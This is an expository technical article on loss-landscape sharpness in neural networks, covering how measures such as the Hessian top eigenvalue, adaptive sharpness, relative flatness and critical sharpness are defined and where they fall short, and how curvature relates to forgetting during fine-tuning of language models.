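# Loss-landscape sharpness and the brittleness of neural networks trained on new domains

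## What sharpness, forgetting and distribution shift are

The sharpness of a neural network is how steeply its error rises when its parameters change slightly. If the error hardly changes, the network is flat. The idea arose in the 1990s to explain why some networks handle new data better than others with the same training score. Researchers now also use it to explain why networks lose old abilities when they are trained on new material. For example, a language model trained on web pages and then on source code may become worse at web pages. On this account, training on new material damages the old abilities of a sharp network more easily than those of a flat one. Some evidence supports the account, but it has several gaps, and much of the confusion comes from terms that have more than one meaning.

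### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. A small modern language model has about a billion of them. Training needs a single score for how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that followed. For a fixed set of data, the loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss at every possible setting of the weights.

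The gradient is the list of slopes of that surface, one for each weight. Training computes the gradient on a small sample of the data (a batch), moves the weights a short way downhill, and repeats. The learning rate sets the length of each step. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower, so the gradient there is zero. Large language models rarely reach an exact minimum before training ends, though people often call the point they do reach a minimum.

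A loss with one weight, L(w) = ½hw², shows what sharp and flat mean. It is a parabola with its minimum at w = 0. Its slope is hw, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is h everywhere. Moving the weight a distance δ from the minimum raises the loss by ½hδ², so the minimum is sharp when h is large and flat when h is small. The loss at the minimum is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from the final training loss which kind of minimum a network has reached. If a rise of up to ε is acceptable, the weight can move up to √(2ε/h) in either direction, a distance that shrinks as h grows.

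For many weights, a matrix takes the place of h. The Hessian, H, has one row and one column per weight, and each entry is a second derivative of the loss: how fast the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. For a small change δ in the weights (now a vector), with gradient g,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

At a minimum of the loss, the middle term vanishes, so the increase in loss from a small change depends only on curvature. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions along which the surface splits into separate parabolas. Each eigenvalue λ is the h of its parabola, so the loss increases by the sum of the terms ½λᵢδᵢ². Steep directions have large eigenvalues and flat directions have small ones. A point is a minimum if its gradient is zero and every eigenvalue is positive. If the gradient is zero but the eigenvalues have mixed signs, the point is a saddle,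 where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe saddles as more common than minima.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest eigenvalue, or top eigenvalue, as the most studied measure of sharpness. Other measures exist, and this one has a well-known flaw in that rescaling the weights of many networks can change the eigenvalues without changing the outputs.

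A Hessian is computed from a loss on a particular data set, so a description of weights as "sharp" is incomplete unless it names the data. The same weights can sit in a wide basin of the loss on web text and on a steep slope of the loss on source code. When training switches from web text to code, the code loss determines how the weights move, but the web-text loss determines how much that movement hurts performance on web text. Kalra and colleagues devised a measure of the curvature of one loss while training lowers another.

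### Where the flat-minimum idea came from

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997; earlier version, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, 1994) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted flat minima because of the minimum description length principle from information theory. Under this principle, the best model of some data minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its mistakes. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) had already applied the principle to neural networks.

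The sharper a minimum is, the more digits each weight needs, because a small rounding error raises the loss more. With one weight, curvature h and an allowed rise in loss of ε, the tolerable error is √(2ε/h). Writing the weight to that precision takes about ½log₂h bits plus a constant, so higher curvature makes the description longer. For a whole network, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a box around the weights within which the outputs hardly change, and trained for both low error and a large box. The negative logarithm of the box's volume is, up to a constant, the number of bits the weights need.

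In one test of the flat-minimum method, the labels and inputs were noisy enough that no method could misclassify fewer than 9.27% of the examples. Ten networks with ordinary training had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with the flat-minimum method were at most 0.25 points above it. The flat networks also had only one hidden unit left, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flatness from that of small size, though the description-length argument links the two anyway.

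*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) returned to the idea with larger networks. Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches, which let many processors share the work, did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was mostly about equal, but test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six networks. The smallest gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the gap was 5.3 points (63.1% against 57.8%) for a deep network that sorted small photographs into a hundred classes.

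They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and measured sharpness as the scaled increase over the loss at the centre. (For a small enough box, this is related to the top eigenvalue but is a different quantity.) The large-batch solutions were sharper by one to two orders of magnitude. For one network trained on ten classes of photographs, sharpness was 707 with large batches and 29 with small ones. They attributed this to noise, because a gradient from a small batch is a rough estimate, and the resulting jitter knocks the weights out of narrow ravines but not out of wide basins. They also found that even the sharp solutions were steep in only a small share of directions, about 5% of the space, and fairly flat in the rest.

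In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) disputed that large batches inherently make networks generalize worse. Large batches mean fewer weight updates for the same amount of data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that, with enough updates, the gap in test accuracy between large-batch and small-batch training disappeared entirely. This result doesn't settle whether sharpness had caused the gap or merely accompanied it. In later studies, which Kalra and colleagues summarize, flatter solutions generalize better in some settings and worse in others.

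Keskar and colleagues trained a network, froze it, and tested it on new examples from the same source as the training data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did the same in their noisy classification task, though their stock-market experiment, with training data from 1966 to 1972 and test data from 1973 to 1990, comes closer to a change of source. Neither group trained its networks further on different data. The experiments that made flatness famous are therefore mostly evidence about ordinary generalization, and anyone who extends them to forgetting or to unfamiliar data needs a further argument.

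### Three questions behind the word "robust"

Large models usually go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining is the long stage and uses a broad collection of data. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on narrower data, such as mathematics problems or examples of following instructions. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as web text, source code or sketches, and fine-tuning often moves the model to a new domain.

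It is tempting to ask whether a flat network is more robust to such a change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that "robust" means little until one has said what is supposed to stay stable and under changes to what, as well as how large the changes may be and how much wobble is acceptable. For sharp and flat networks this gives three separate questions:

- The weights change, because training continues on a new domain. How well does the network still do on the old one? The performance it loses there is forgetting.
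- The weights change in the same way. How well does the network do on the new domain? Its ability to learn new data from where it stands is its plasticity.
- The weights stay put and the inputs change. How well does the network cope? The difference between the data it trained on and the data it now meets is a distribution shift.

Learning the new domain is not strictly a matter of robustness, since the aim is for performance to change. It belongs on the list because a measurement of forgetting is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network learned. For example, a network whose weights never change would show no forgetting, but it would also have learned nothing.

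The same fine-tuned language model can do well on a new domain and still lose some of its old ability. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models (15 to 90 million weights) on C4, a collection of web text, and fine-tuned them on data that included school mathematics, Python code and question answering. They then measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, on C4 to see how much of the old ability survived, and on held-out examples from the fine-tuning source to see how well the model had learned the new domain. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to handle images as well as text. Longer pretraining kept improving the score on the visual task while scores on some general reasoning benchmarks got worse, which is one form of what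 they call catastrophic overtraining. A test of distribution shift would instead measure how well the model trained on web text predicts the next token in Python code without any fine-tuning.

Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that had graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists. In a field study in Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Forgetting cannot explain the failure, because the model's weights had not changed. The Hessian does not obviously bear on it either, since curvature describes how the loss changes when the weights change, and here only the lighting changed. If engineers had then retrained the model on the dim photographs, they would have had to check both whether it could grade those and whether it could still grade the bright ones.

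Training for flatness might improve one of these results without changing the others. One way to do it is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point in weight space. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts and colleagues (2026) claim a better trade-off between learning and forgetting in fine-tuned models. This claim doesn't cover how a frozen model performs in a dark clinic.

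### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

The literature uses "out of distribution", or OOD, for two of the three questions, which makes them harder to keep apart. In work on distribution shift, the term means inputs unlike the model's training data, such as the dim retinal photographs. In several papers on fine-tuning, it means only that a test differs from the fine-tuning data, even though the model may have been good at that test well before fine-tuning.

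*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measures a model's loss on data called D_OOD before and after fine-tuning, and defines catastrophic forgetting as a much greater loss afterwards. Its "OOD score" comes from six tasks that probe general abilities, and the paper says this score can be read as a measure of what the base model could do. Springer and colleagues likewise use "OOD" for performance on ten common benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and question answering, and "ID" (in-distribution) for performance on the fine-tuning task. In these papers, a falling OOD score is therefore forgetting, and the ID score shows how well the model learned the new task.

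Confusing forgetting with distribution shift matters because the claim "flatter models do better out of distribution" could mean that they forget less or that they handle unfamiliar inputs better, and these findings need quite different experiments. Measuring forgetting requires fine-tuning the model and rerunning the old tests, while measuring robustness to distribution shift requires testing the model on unfamiliar inputs without changing its weights.

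### What "brittle" can mean

Sharp networks are suspected of having problems with their representations as well as their performance. Representations are the patterns of internal activation by which a network encodes its inputs. A well-trained language model might encode two phrasings of the same thought in nearly the same pattern, which lets later layers treat them alike. Feature drift is the change in these patterns between two points in training.

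We can call a representation brittle if further training on a new domain changes it enough to damage earlier abilities. The definition requires both change and damage because a change in one layer may be harmless if the next layer adjusts to match, and abilities may also be damaged while the representation stays intact, for example if the model changes how it turns that representation into words. Brittleness in this sense depends on the new domain and the amount of training, whereas the top eigenvalue describes only the steepest direction at a single point in weight space, which fine-tuning may never take.

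Brittleness in this sense has no standard measure, so researchers build their own measures of drift and pair them with test scores. Rofin and colleagues compute the average angle between the main directions of activation before and after fine-tuning. They also tried CKA, a widely used index of similarity between representations, but found it too noisy to use. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, check whether a model still encodes interchangeable expressions alike. A network could change a lot by one of these measures and hardly at all by the other, because they measure different properties.

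Luo and colleagues also give a good reason to make the second measurement. They trained small models on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable expressions for each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked half of those expressions. The models soon almost never produced the missing expressions. Yet when one appeared in the input, they still encoded it almost exactly like its remaining synonyms and could use it to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Someone who measured only the output would have concluded much too early that the representation was gone.

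## How sharpness is measured

Measuring sharpness requires choosing which changes to the weights to consider, how large they may be, and which data to compute the loss on. Measures that differ in these choices can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Several measures also share the top eigenvalue's flaw, which is that they can give different values to two networks that compute exactly the same function.

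A very small network makes this easy to check by hand. It has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, which equals w₁w₂x. Suppose its only training example is the input 1 with the target 1, and its loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives a loss of zero, so the minima form a curve. At any point on that curve, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in its other two entries.

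### Curvature at a single point

For the small network, the top eigenvalue λ_max equals w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1). The other eigenvalue is 0 because the loss does not rise along the curve of minima.

The full Hessian H of a large model is too big to write out, since a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. Power iteration avoids this by starting from a random vector v, computing the product Hv, rescaling the result to length one, and repeating until the vector settles on the direction of largest curvature. Software can compute Hv without forming H, by differentiating twice. Kalra and colleagues explain that this is still impractical for large language models, because the iteration can take hundreds of rounds and may fail to converge, and fast implementations of attention (the operation by which a language model relates tokens to each other) typically have no code for second derivatives.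 Most earlier studies therefore used networks of around ten million weights.

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions. Hutchinson's method, a common way to estimate the trace, averages vᵀHv over many random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. Each vector requires one product Hv. Unlike the top eigenvalue, the trace can fail to distinguish one steep direction from many gently curved ones. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 0 has the same trace as a Hessian with 100 eigenvalues of 1, although their top eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Away from a minimum, negative eigenvalues can also cancel positive ones, so a small trace does not guarantee a flat surface.

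Directional curvature describes one direction u that the researcher chooses:

uᵀHu / ‖u‖².

The curvature along a unit vector u, uᵀHu, is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of u along its eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Measuring it takes little compute, either one product Hv or three evaluations of the loss, at the current weights and a short distance away in each direction along u. At (10, 0.1), the small network has a curvature of 0.01 along w₁ and 100 along w₂, so the loss is nearly flat or sharply curved depending on which weight moves. To choose u, the researcher needs to know in advance which direction the weights will move.

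### The rise in loss within a radius

Curvature describes an infinitely small neighbourhood, whereas training takes steps of a definite size. Other measures therefore change the weights by a definite amount and record how much the loss rises. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compare the two main versions. Without their correction for the scale of the weights, the worst-case version is

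S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ no longer than ρ,

and the average-case version is

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where each entry of δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ.

At a minimum, when the radius ρ is small, the worst-case rise S_max is about ½ρ²λ_max and the average-case rise S_avg is about ½ρ²tr(H), where λ_max is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian H and tr(H) is its trace. In S_max, ρ limits the length of the whole perturbation, while in S_avg it sets the size of the noise on each weight. Across n weights, that noise has a total length of about ρ√n, which is about 30,000 times ρ for a billion weights.

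S_max stops resembling the top eigenvalue when the gradient g is not zero. A step of length ρ along the gradient then raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, which is much larger than the curvature term when ρ is small. If a model stopped training before reaching a minimum, as large language models usually do, a large S_max may therefore reflect only the gradient. The average-case version avoids this problem because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill, so the gradient term cancels.

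Finding the worst change is itself an optimization problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues use an algorithm that climbs the loss and adjusts its own step size, and report that about 20 steps are typically enough. Each step needs a gradient, and a search that stops too early underestimates the sharpness. Average-case sharpness needs only a forward pass (a calculation of the loss without a gradient) for each draw of noise.

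Measured sharpness also depends on the data used. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute the rise in loss separately on small random sets of training examples, mostly of 256, and average the results. The worst change to the weights is found separately for each set, so this average is at least as large as the worst rise on all the data together. They compare only networks with the same architecture, evaluated on the same examples, because changing either one changes the loss surface. In a simple model where they knew which measure governed generalization, the right measure depended heavily on the data.

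### The same function with two different sharpness values

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalization in deep networks. Their main example is the rectifier network, in which each hidden unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by any positive number multiplies its output by that number, so dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output of the network unchanged. This rescaling does change the Hessian, and Dinh and colleagues used it to construct equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharp minima.

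The small network computes 1 × 1 × x = x at (1, 1) and 10 × 0.1 × x = x at (10, 0.1). The two versions give the same output for every input, so they must generalize equally well, but their top eigenvalues are 1² + 1² = 2 and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. At (1000, 0.001), the network still computes x, and the top eigenvalue is about a million.

The trace equals the largest eigenvalue at both minima, because the other eigenvalue is zero, so it doesn't help. Measuring the worst-case rise in loss within a fixed radius doesn't help either. With ρ = 0.1, the rise is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). In their large-batch experiments, Keskar and colleagues partly allowed for scale by letting each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1), so larger weights could move further. For small ε, this cuts the ratio of sharpness between the two minima from 50 to about 9. Andriushchenko and colleagues also conclude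 that this version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The objection from Dinh and colleagues concerns generalization, which depends only on the function a network computes. It applies less directly to forgetting, which also depends on the weights from which further training starts. Suppose the target of the small network changes from 1 to 1.1, and each version takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The product of the weights goes from 1 to 1.002 in the flat version and from 1 to 1.100 in the sharp one. The loss on the old target is now 0.000002 for the flat version and 0.005 for the sharp one. The raw top eigenvalue reflects this difference, which a measure that gave both versions the same value would not show. But the sharp version has also learned the new target almost completely, while the flat one has hardly begun. If the flat version trains until it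 reaches 1.1, its loss on the old target will also be 0.005.

### Correcting for the scale of the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures each change relative to the size of the weight it alters, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the worst-case version, the limit on length applies to the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| instead of δ itself, and in the average-case version, the noise on each weight has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|.

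Measuring each weight's change as a fraction of that weight removes the discrepancy in the small network. The weights become w₁(1 + ε₁) and w₂(1 + ε₂), and their product is w₁w₂(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂), which depends on the original weights only through w₁w₂. Since w₁w₂ = 1 at both minima, any given ε₁ and ε₂ raise the loss by the same amount at each, so the worst-case and average rises are also the same. For a small radius ρ, the worst-case rise is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which |wᵢ||wⱼ| multiplies the entry in row i and column j. That eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

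Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the same argument covers the main rescalings in modern image networks. For example, a normalization layer cancels the scale of the layer before it, so multiplying all of that earlier layer's weights by ten does not change the output. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, some of these rescalings preserve the network's output only approximately, because the usual activation function is not exactly proportional to its input.

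The proof that adaptive sharpness is invariant applies only to changes that multiply individual weights by constants. Attention also allows a broader kind of change, because its scores depend on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix A and W_K by the inverse transpose of A doesn't change that product, but it can mix the entries within each matrix, which rescaling individual weights cannot do. Two transformers that compute the same function can therefore still have different adaptive sharpness.

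Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its output scores by ten makes it more confident without changing which class it picks. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), then falls towards zero, and adaptive sharpness falls with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues remove the overall scale by dividing the scores for each input by their standard deviation across classes. This correction is suited to comparing classifiers by their error rates. It would discard relevant information if the loss itself were of interest, because confidence is part of what a language model learns.

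### Relative flatness and its proxy

Relative flatness, proposed by Petzka and colleagues in 2021, takes a different route to the same goal. It splits the network into a feature extractor and the layer that follows it, and multiplies the curvature of that layer by the size of its weights. If wᵢ is the vector of weights for output i, and Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that links wᵢ and wⱼ, the definition is

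κ = Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ tr(Hᵢⱼ),

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product. In the small network, the last layer is the single weight w₂, its curvature is w₁², and κ = w₂²w₁². This is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

For a classifier, κ has a form that is cheap to compute. Let h be the vector of features that the last layer receives, and W the weight matrix with one row per class. The score of a class is the inner product of its row with h. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives a vector of class probabilities p. For one example with cross-entropy loss,

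κ = ‖h‖² tr(WᵀPW), where P = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The trace in this formula is a variance. Draw a class at random with probabilities p, look up its row in W, and the trace is how widely that row varies from draw to draw. Researchers often use a simpler upper bound in its place:

B = ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights in the layer. This replaces the spread of the rows with their overall size, and Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the substitution causes trouble.

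Adding the same vector v to every row of W raises every class score by ⟨v, h⟩. Softmax cancels a common increase, so the predictions don't change. The exact κ doesn't change either, because adding a constant does not alter a variance. But ‖W‖² can grow without limit, and the proxy B grows with it. For example, with two classes, one feature h = 1, and rows 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and κ and B are both 0.42. Adding 10 to each row gives 11 and 9, which leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but raises B to 42.4.

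An ordinary convention has an effect similar to adding 10 to every row. Statisticians often choose one class as a reference and subtract its row from all the others, which leaves the reference class with a row of zeros. In the example, the rows 1 and −1 become 2 and 0, and B doubles to 0.84. Opazo proves that, in general, the proxy doubles on average over the choice of reference class. Choosing class r multiplies the proxy by 1 + K‖w_c,r‖²/‖W_c‖², where K is the number of classes, W_c is the matrix whose rows add up to zero, and w_c,r is its row r. The mean of this factor over all K choices is exactly 2.

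The repair is to subtract the mean row from every row before computing the proxy:

B_c = ‖W_c‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²).

Adding a vector to every row changes the mean row by the same vector, so the subtraction removes it. B_c is also the smallest value of B among all equivalent versions of W, and it remains an upper bound on κ.

Opazo compared the two proxies in five image classifiers, stored in the usual way and trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The uncentred proxy started 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights, then brought the two closer together. Rewriting the same five networks with each class in turn as the reference gave factors between 1.94 and 2.05. Even with centring, the bound is very loose. On small transformers trained to do modular addition, B_c was more than 100 times the exact κ. Computing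 the exact value takes about as much computation as running the last layer once more, so there is little reason to measure a network with either proxy.

The defect matters in practice when someone trains a network to raise or lower the proxy, as earlier researchers had done to test whether flatness causes generalization. Opazo prepared 45 pairs of models with identical predictions, shifting the rows of one model in each pair until its uncentred proxy was 100 times as large. After one training step that included the uncentred proxy, the two models in every pair made different predictions. In the five image networks trained from end to end, some class probability differed by at least 0.99. With the centred proxy, the predictions in each pair remained identical almost to the limit of numerical precision. The hundredfold difference is deliberately extreme, so these tests show that the defect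 is real but not that it spoiled any earlier experiment. In a separate test, five pairs of networks had uncentred values about 100 times apart during training, but everything that affects their predictions was equal. The two networks in each pair began to generalize at exactly the same step.

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN*, make a competing claim: that their version of relative flatness does not depend on the parameterization. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and in particular for those whose last layer averages over all positions in the image before it assigns a class. For one input, the measure is essentially

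‖φ‖² Σₜ ‖kₜ‖² pₜ(1 − pₜ),

where φ is the average image patch that the last layer receives, kₜ the filter for class t, and pₜ the probability of that class. A closed formula like this is very fast. In one of their timing tests, it took 0.0008 seconds, against 3.1 seconds for Hutchinson's method with 500 random vectors, and it was far more accurate.

The claim of invariance is only partly right. Multiplying all the features by a number and dividing the filters by it leaves the measure unchanged, so it has the same value for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But Opazo's shift changes the measure, because the formula keeps only the terms that pair each filter with itself. The original definition also has terms that pair different filters, and without them the sum is no longer a variance. For the two-class example, the measure is 0.21 with rows 1 and −1 and 21.2 with rows 11 and 9, while the exact κ is 0.42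 in both cases.

Taleghani and colleagues also describe the measure as invariant to rescaling each unit by its own factor, but a short calculation contradicts this. Features (1, 1) and a filter (1, 1) give a score of 2. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing the first filter weight by 10 leaves the score at 2, but the product ‖φ‖²‖k‖² rises from 4 to about 102. The exact κ has the same limitation. It is invariant to one scale factor per layer, whereas adaptive sharpness is invariant to one per unit.

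The experiments concern ordinary generalization, and the results vary with the architecture. Across 84 versions of ResNet-18, the rank correlation between the measure and the gap between validation and training loss was 0.76. For VGG-16, it was 0.12. All the last-layer measures also omit curvature from the layers below, even though fine-tuning usually changes those layers too.

### Measures for large language models

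Rofin and colleagues wanted to compare checkpoints of language models with billions of weights, for which they considered Hessian eigenvalues infeasible. They added noise to the weights and recorded how much the predictions changed:

E[ D_KL( p_θ+ε(x), p_θ(x) ) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, ε is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and p_θ(x) is the model's distribution over the next token after the text x. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Rofin and colleagues set σ to 0.00001, averaged over ten draws of noise for each batch, and used a 4,000-sample subset of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. The calculation needs only forward passes, and it doesn't need the correct next tokens because it compares the model's predictions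 before and after the noise is added.

They checked the proxy against the true top eigenvalue on checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million weights, and the two tracked each other closely during pretraining. That is reassuring, but it covers only one very small model. There is reason to expect the two to disagree elsewhere, because the proxy is an average-case measure. For small noise, the expected divergence is about ½σ² times the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. A model that became much steeper in one direction and slightly flatter in millions of others could therefore have a higher top eigenvalue and a lower proxy.

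The noise also has the same absolute size for every weight, so rescaling two layers in opposite directions can change the result, much as it can change the trace. Comparisons between models of different sizes also need care because the total length of the noise grows with the number of weights. With σ = 0.00001, it is about 0.04 in Pythia-14m and about 0.3 in a model with a billion weights. The proxy is most convincing for comparing successive checkpoints of one model.

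Kalra and colleagues took another approach, which uses the steps that training takes anyway. Gradient descent on a parabola with curvature h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, where η is the learning rate. If η is greater than 2/h, the weight lands further from the minimum than it started and the loss goes up. The learning rate at which this begins therefore reveals the curvature. For a real network with an update direction Δθ, they define the critical learning rate η_c as the smallest learning rate for which

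L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ),

and critical sharpness as λ_c = 2/η_c.

Finding η_c takes two stages:

1. Start from a guess and compute the loss after a trial step. If the loss is lower than before, keep doubling the learning rate until the loss exceeds its starting value. If it is higher, keep halving until it does not. Either way, η_c now lies between two values that differ by a factor of two.
2. Try the midpoint. If the loss there is higher than at the start, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the interval, and otherwise the new lower end. Repeat until the ends differ by no more than one part in sixteen, and take their average.

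Suppose the true curvature along the step is 150, so η_c is 0.01333, and the first guess is 0.01. The loss falls at 0.01 and rises at 0.02. Testing the midpoints 0.015, 0.0125, 0.01375 and 0.013125 narrows the interval to between 0.013125 and 0.01375. The average of these two values is 0.01344, which gives a λ_c of 149. The search takes six forward passes, in line with the five or six that Kalra and colleagues report. The first measurement in a run may need more if the guess is poor, but later searches start from the previous answer. The trial steps do not alter the model.

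The relation to the top eigenvalue follows from approximating the loss along the step by a parabola:

L(θ − ηΔθ) ≈ L(θ) − ηΔθᵀg + ½η²ΔθᵀHΔθ.

The loss regains its starting value when η = 2Δθᵀg / ΔθᵀHΔθ, so critical sharpness is approximately

λ_dir = ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg.

Kalra and colleagues call this quantity directional sharpness. It is easy to confuse with directional curvature, which divides by the squared length of Δθ instead of by the dot product of Δθ with the gradient. Doubling the length of Δθ doubles directional sharpness but does not change directional curvature. In plain gradient descent, Δθ is the gradient itself, so both equal gᵀHg / gᵀg.

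In that case, λ_dir is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared norm that lies along its eigenvector. It can't exceed λ_max, and it equals λ_max only when the gradient lies entirely along the top eigenvector. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and a tenth of the gradient's squared norm lies along the first eigenvector. Then λ_dir is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. The gap between λ_dir and λ_max can be large in practice. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate was as high as 40/λ_max, twenty times the 2/λ_max predicted from the top eigenvalue alone.

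Researchers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. The corresponding bound uses the top eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled by those step sizes, and it holds only approximately because Adam also carries over momentum from earlier steps. When Kalra and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed this eigenvalue throughout. The two matched less closely in a small image classifier that used its whole training set at every step, where the top eigenvalue rose gradually while critical sharpness stayed almost constant for a time and then jumped.

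Critical sharpness thus depends on the optimizer and the batch as well as on the weights. The published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, did not include the optimizer's internal state, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt it by running the optimizer for 100 steps with the weights held fixed. They also used batches about one-sixtieth the size of the original ones. Trends within such a series of measurements are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values. The same search can also measure the loss on one data set along an update computed from another, and Kalra and colleagues call the result relative critical sharpness.

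In the table below, a measure depends on parameterization if changing the weights can change its value without changing any of the network's outputs.

| Measure | Depends on parameterization? | Depends on direction? | Depends on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | Yes | Steepest direction only | Yes |
| Trace | Yes | No, sums over all directions | Yes |
| Directional curvature | Yes | Yes, the chosen direction | Yes |
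| Worst-case rise within a radius | Yes | Worst change within the radius | Yes |
| Average-case rise within a radius | Yes | No, averages over random changes | Yes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Not on rescaling of units; yes on shifts of classifier rows and on mixing of attention weights | Worst change or average, by version | Yes |
| Relative flatness, exact | Not on one scale factor per layer or on shifts of classifier rows; yes on separate factors per unit | No, sums over the last layer | Yes |
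| Relative-flatness proxy, uncentred | As for the exact version, but also on shifts of classifier rows | No | Yes |
| Relative-flatness proxy, centred | As for the exact version | No | Yes |
| Convolutional measure of Taleghani and colleagues | Not on one scale factor per layer; yes on separate factors per unit and on shifts of classifier rows | No | Yes |
| Gaussian-noise proxy of Rofin and colleagues | Yes | No, averages over random changes | Yes, but only on the inputs |
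| Critical sharpness | Yes, and on the optimizer | Yes, the training update | Yes, including the batch |

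## Why curvature should predict forgetting

When fine-tuning on code moves a model's weights from θ to θ + Δ, its loss on web text usually rises. For a small enough move from a minimum, the rise depends only on how far the weights moved and how sharply the web-text loss curves in that direction. This is the main theoretical reason to expect sharp models to forget more.

### The formula and its bound

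Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the old loss at the old weights. By the second-order expansion, forgetting, measured as the rise in the old loss, is about gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. If training on the old data has made the gradient very small, the first term drops out. Writing c for the directional curvature along Δ, which is ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖², gives

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²c.

A model that moves twice as far in the same direction therefore forgets four times as much. If the curvature were a quarter as large, the model could move twice as far with the same amount of forgetting.

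Directional curvature never exceeds the top eigenvalue λ_max, so the same formula gives a looser bound:

½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½‖Δ‖²λ_max.

This bound depends on how far the weights move but not on the direction. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1. Along the first axis, the old loss rises by ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5. Along the second, it rises by 0.005. Halfway between the axes, the curvature is the average of the two, 50.5, and the loss rises by 0.2525. The top eigenvalue is 100 in all three cases, so the bound is always 0.5, which is exact for the first move but 100 times the actual rise for the second.

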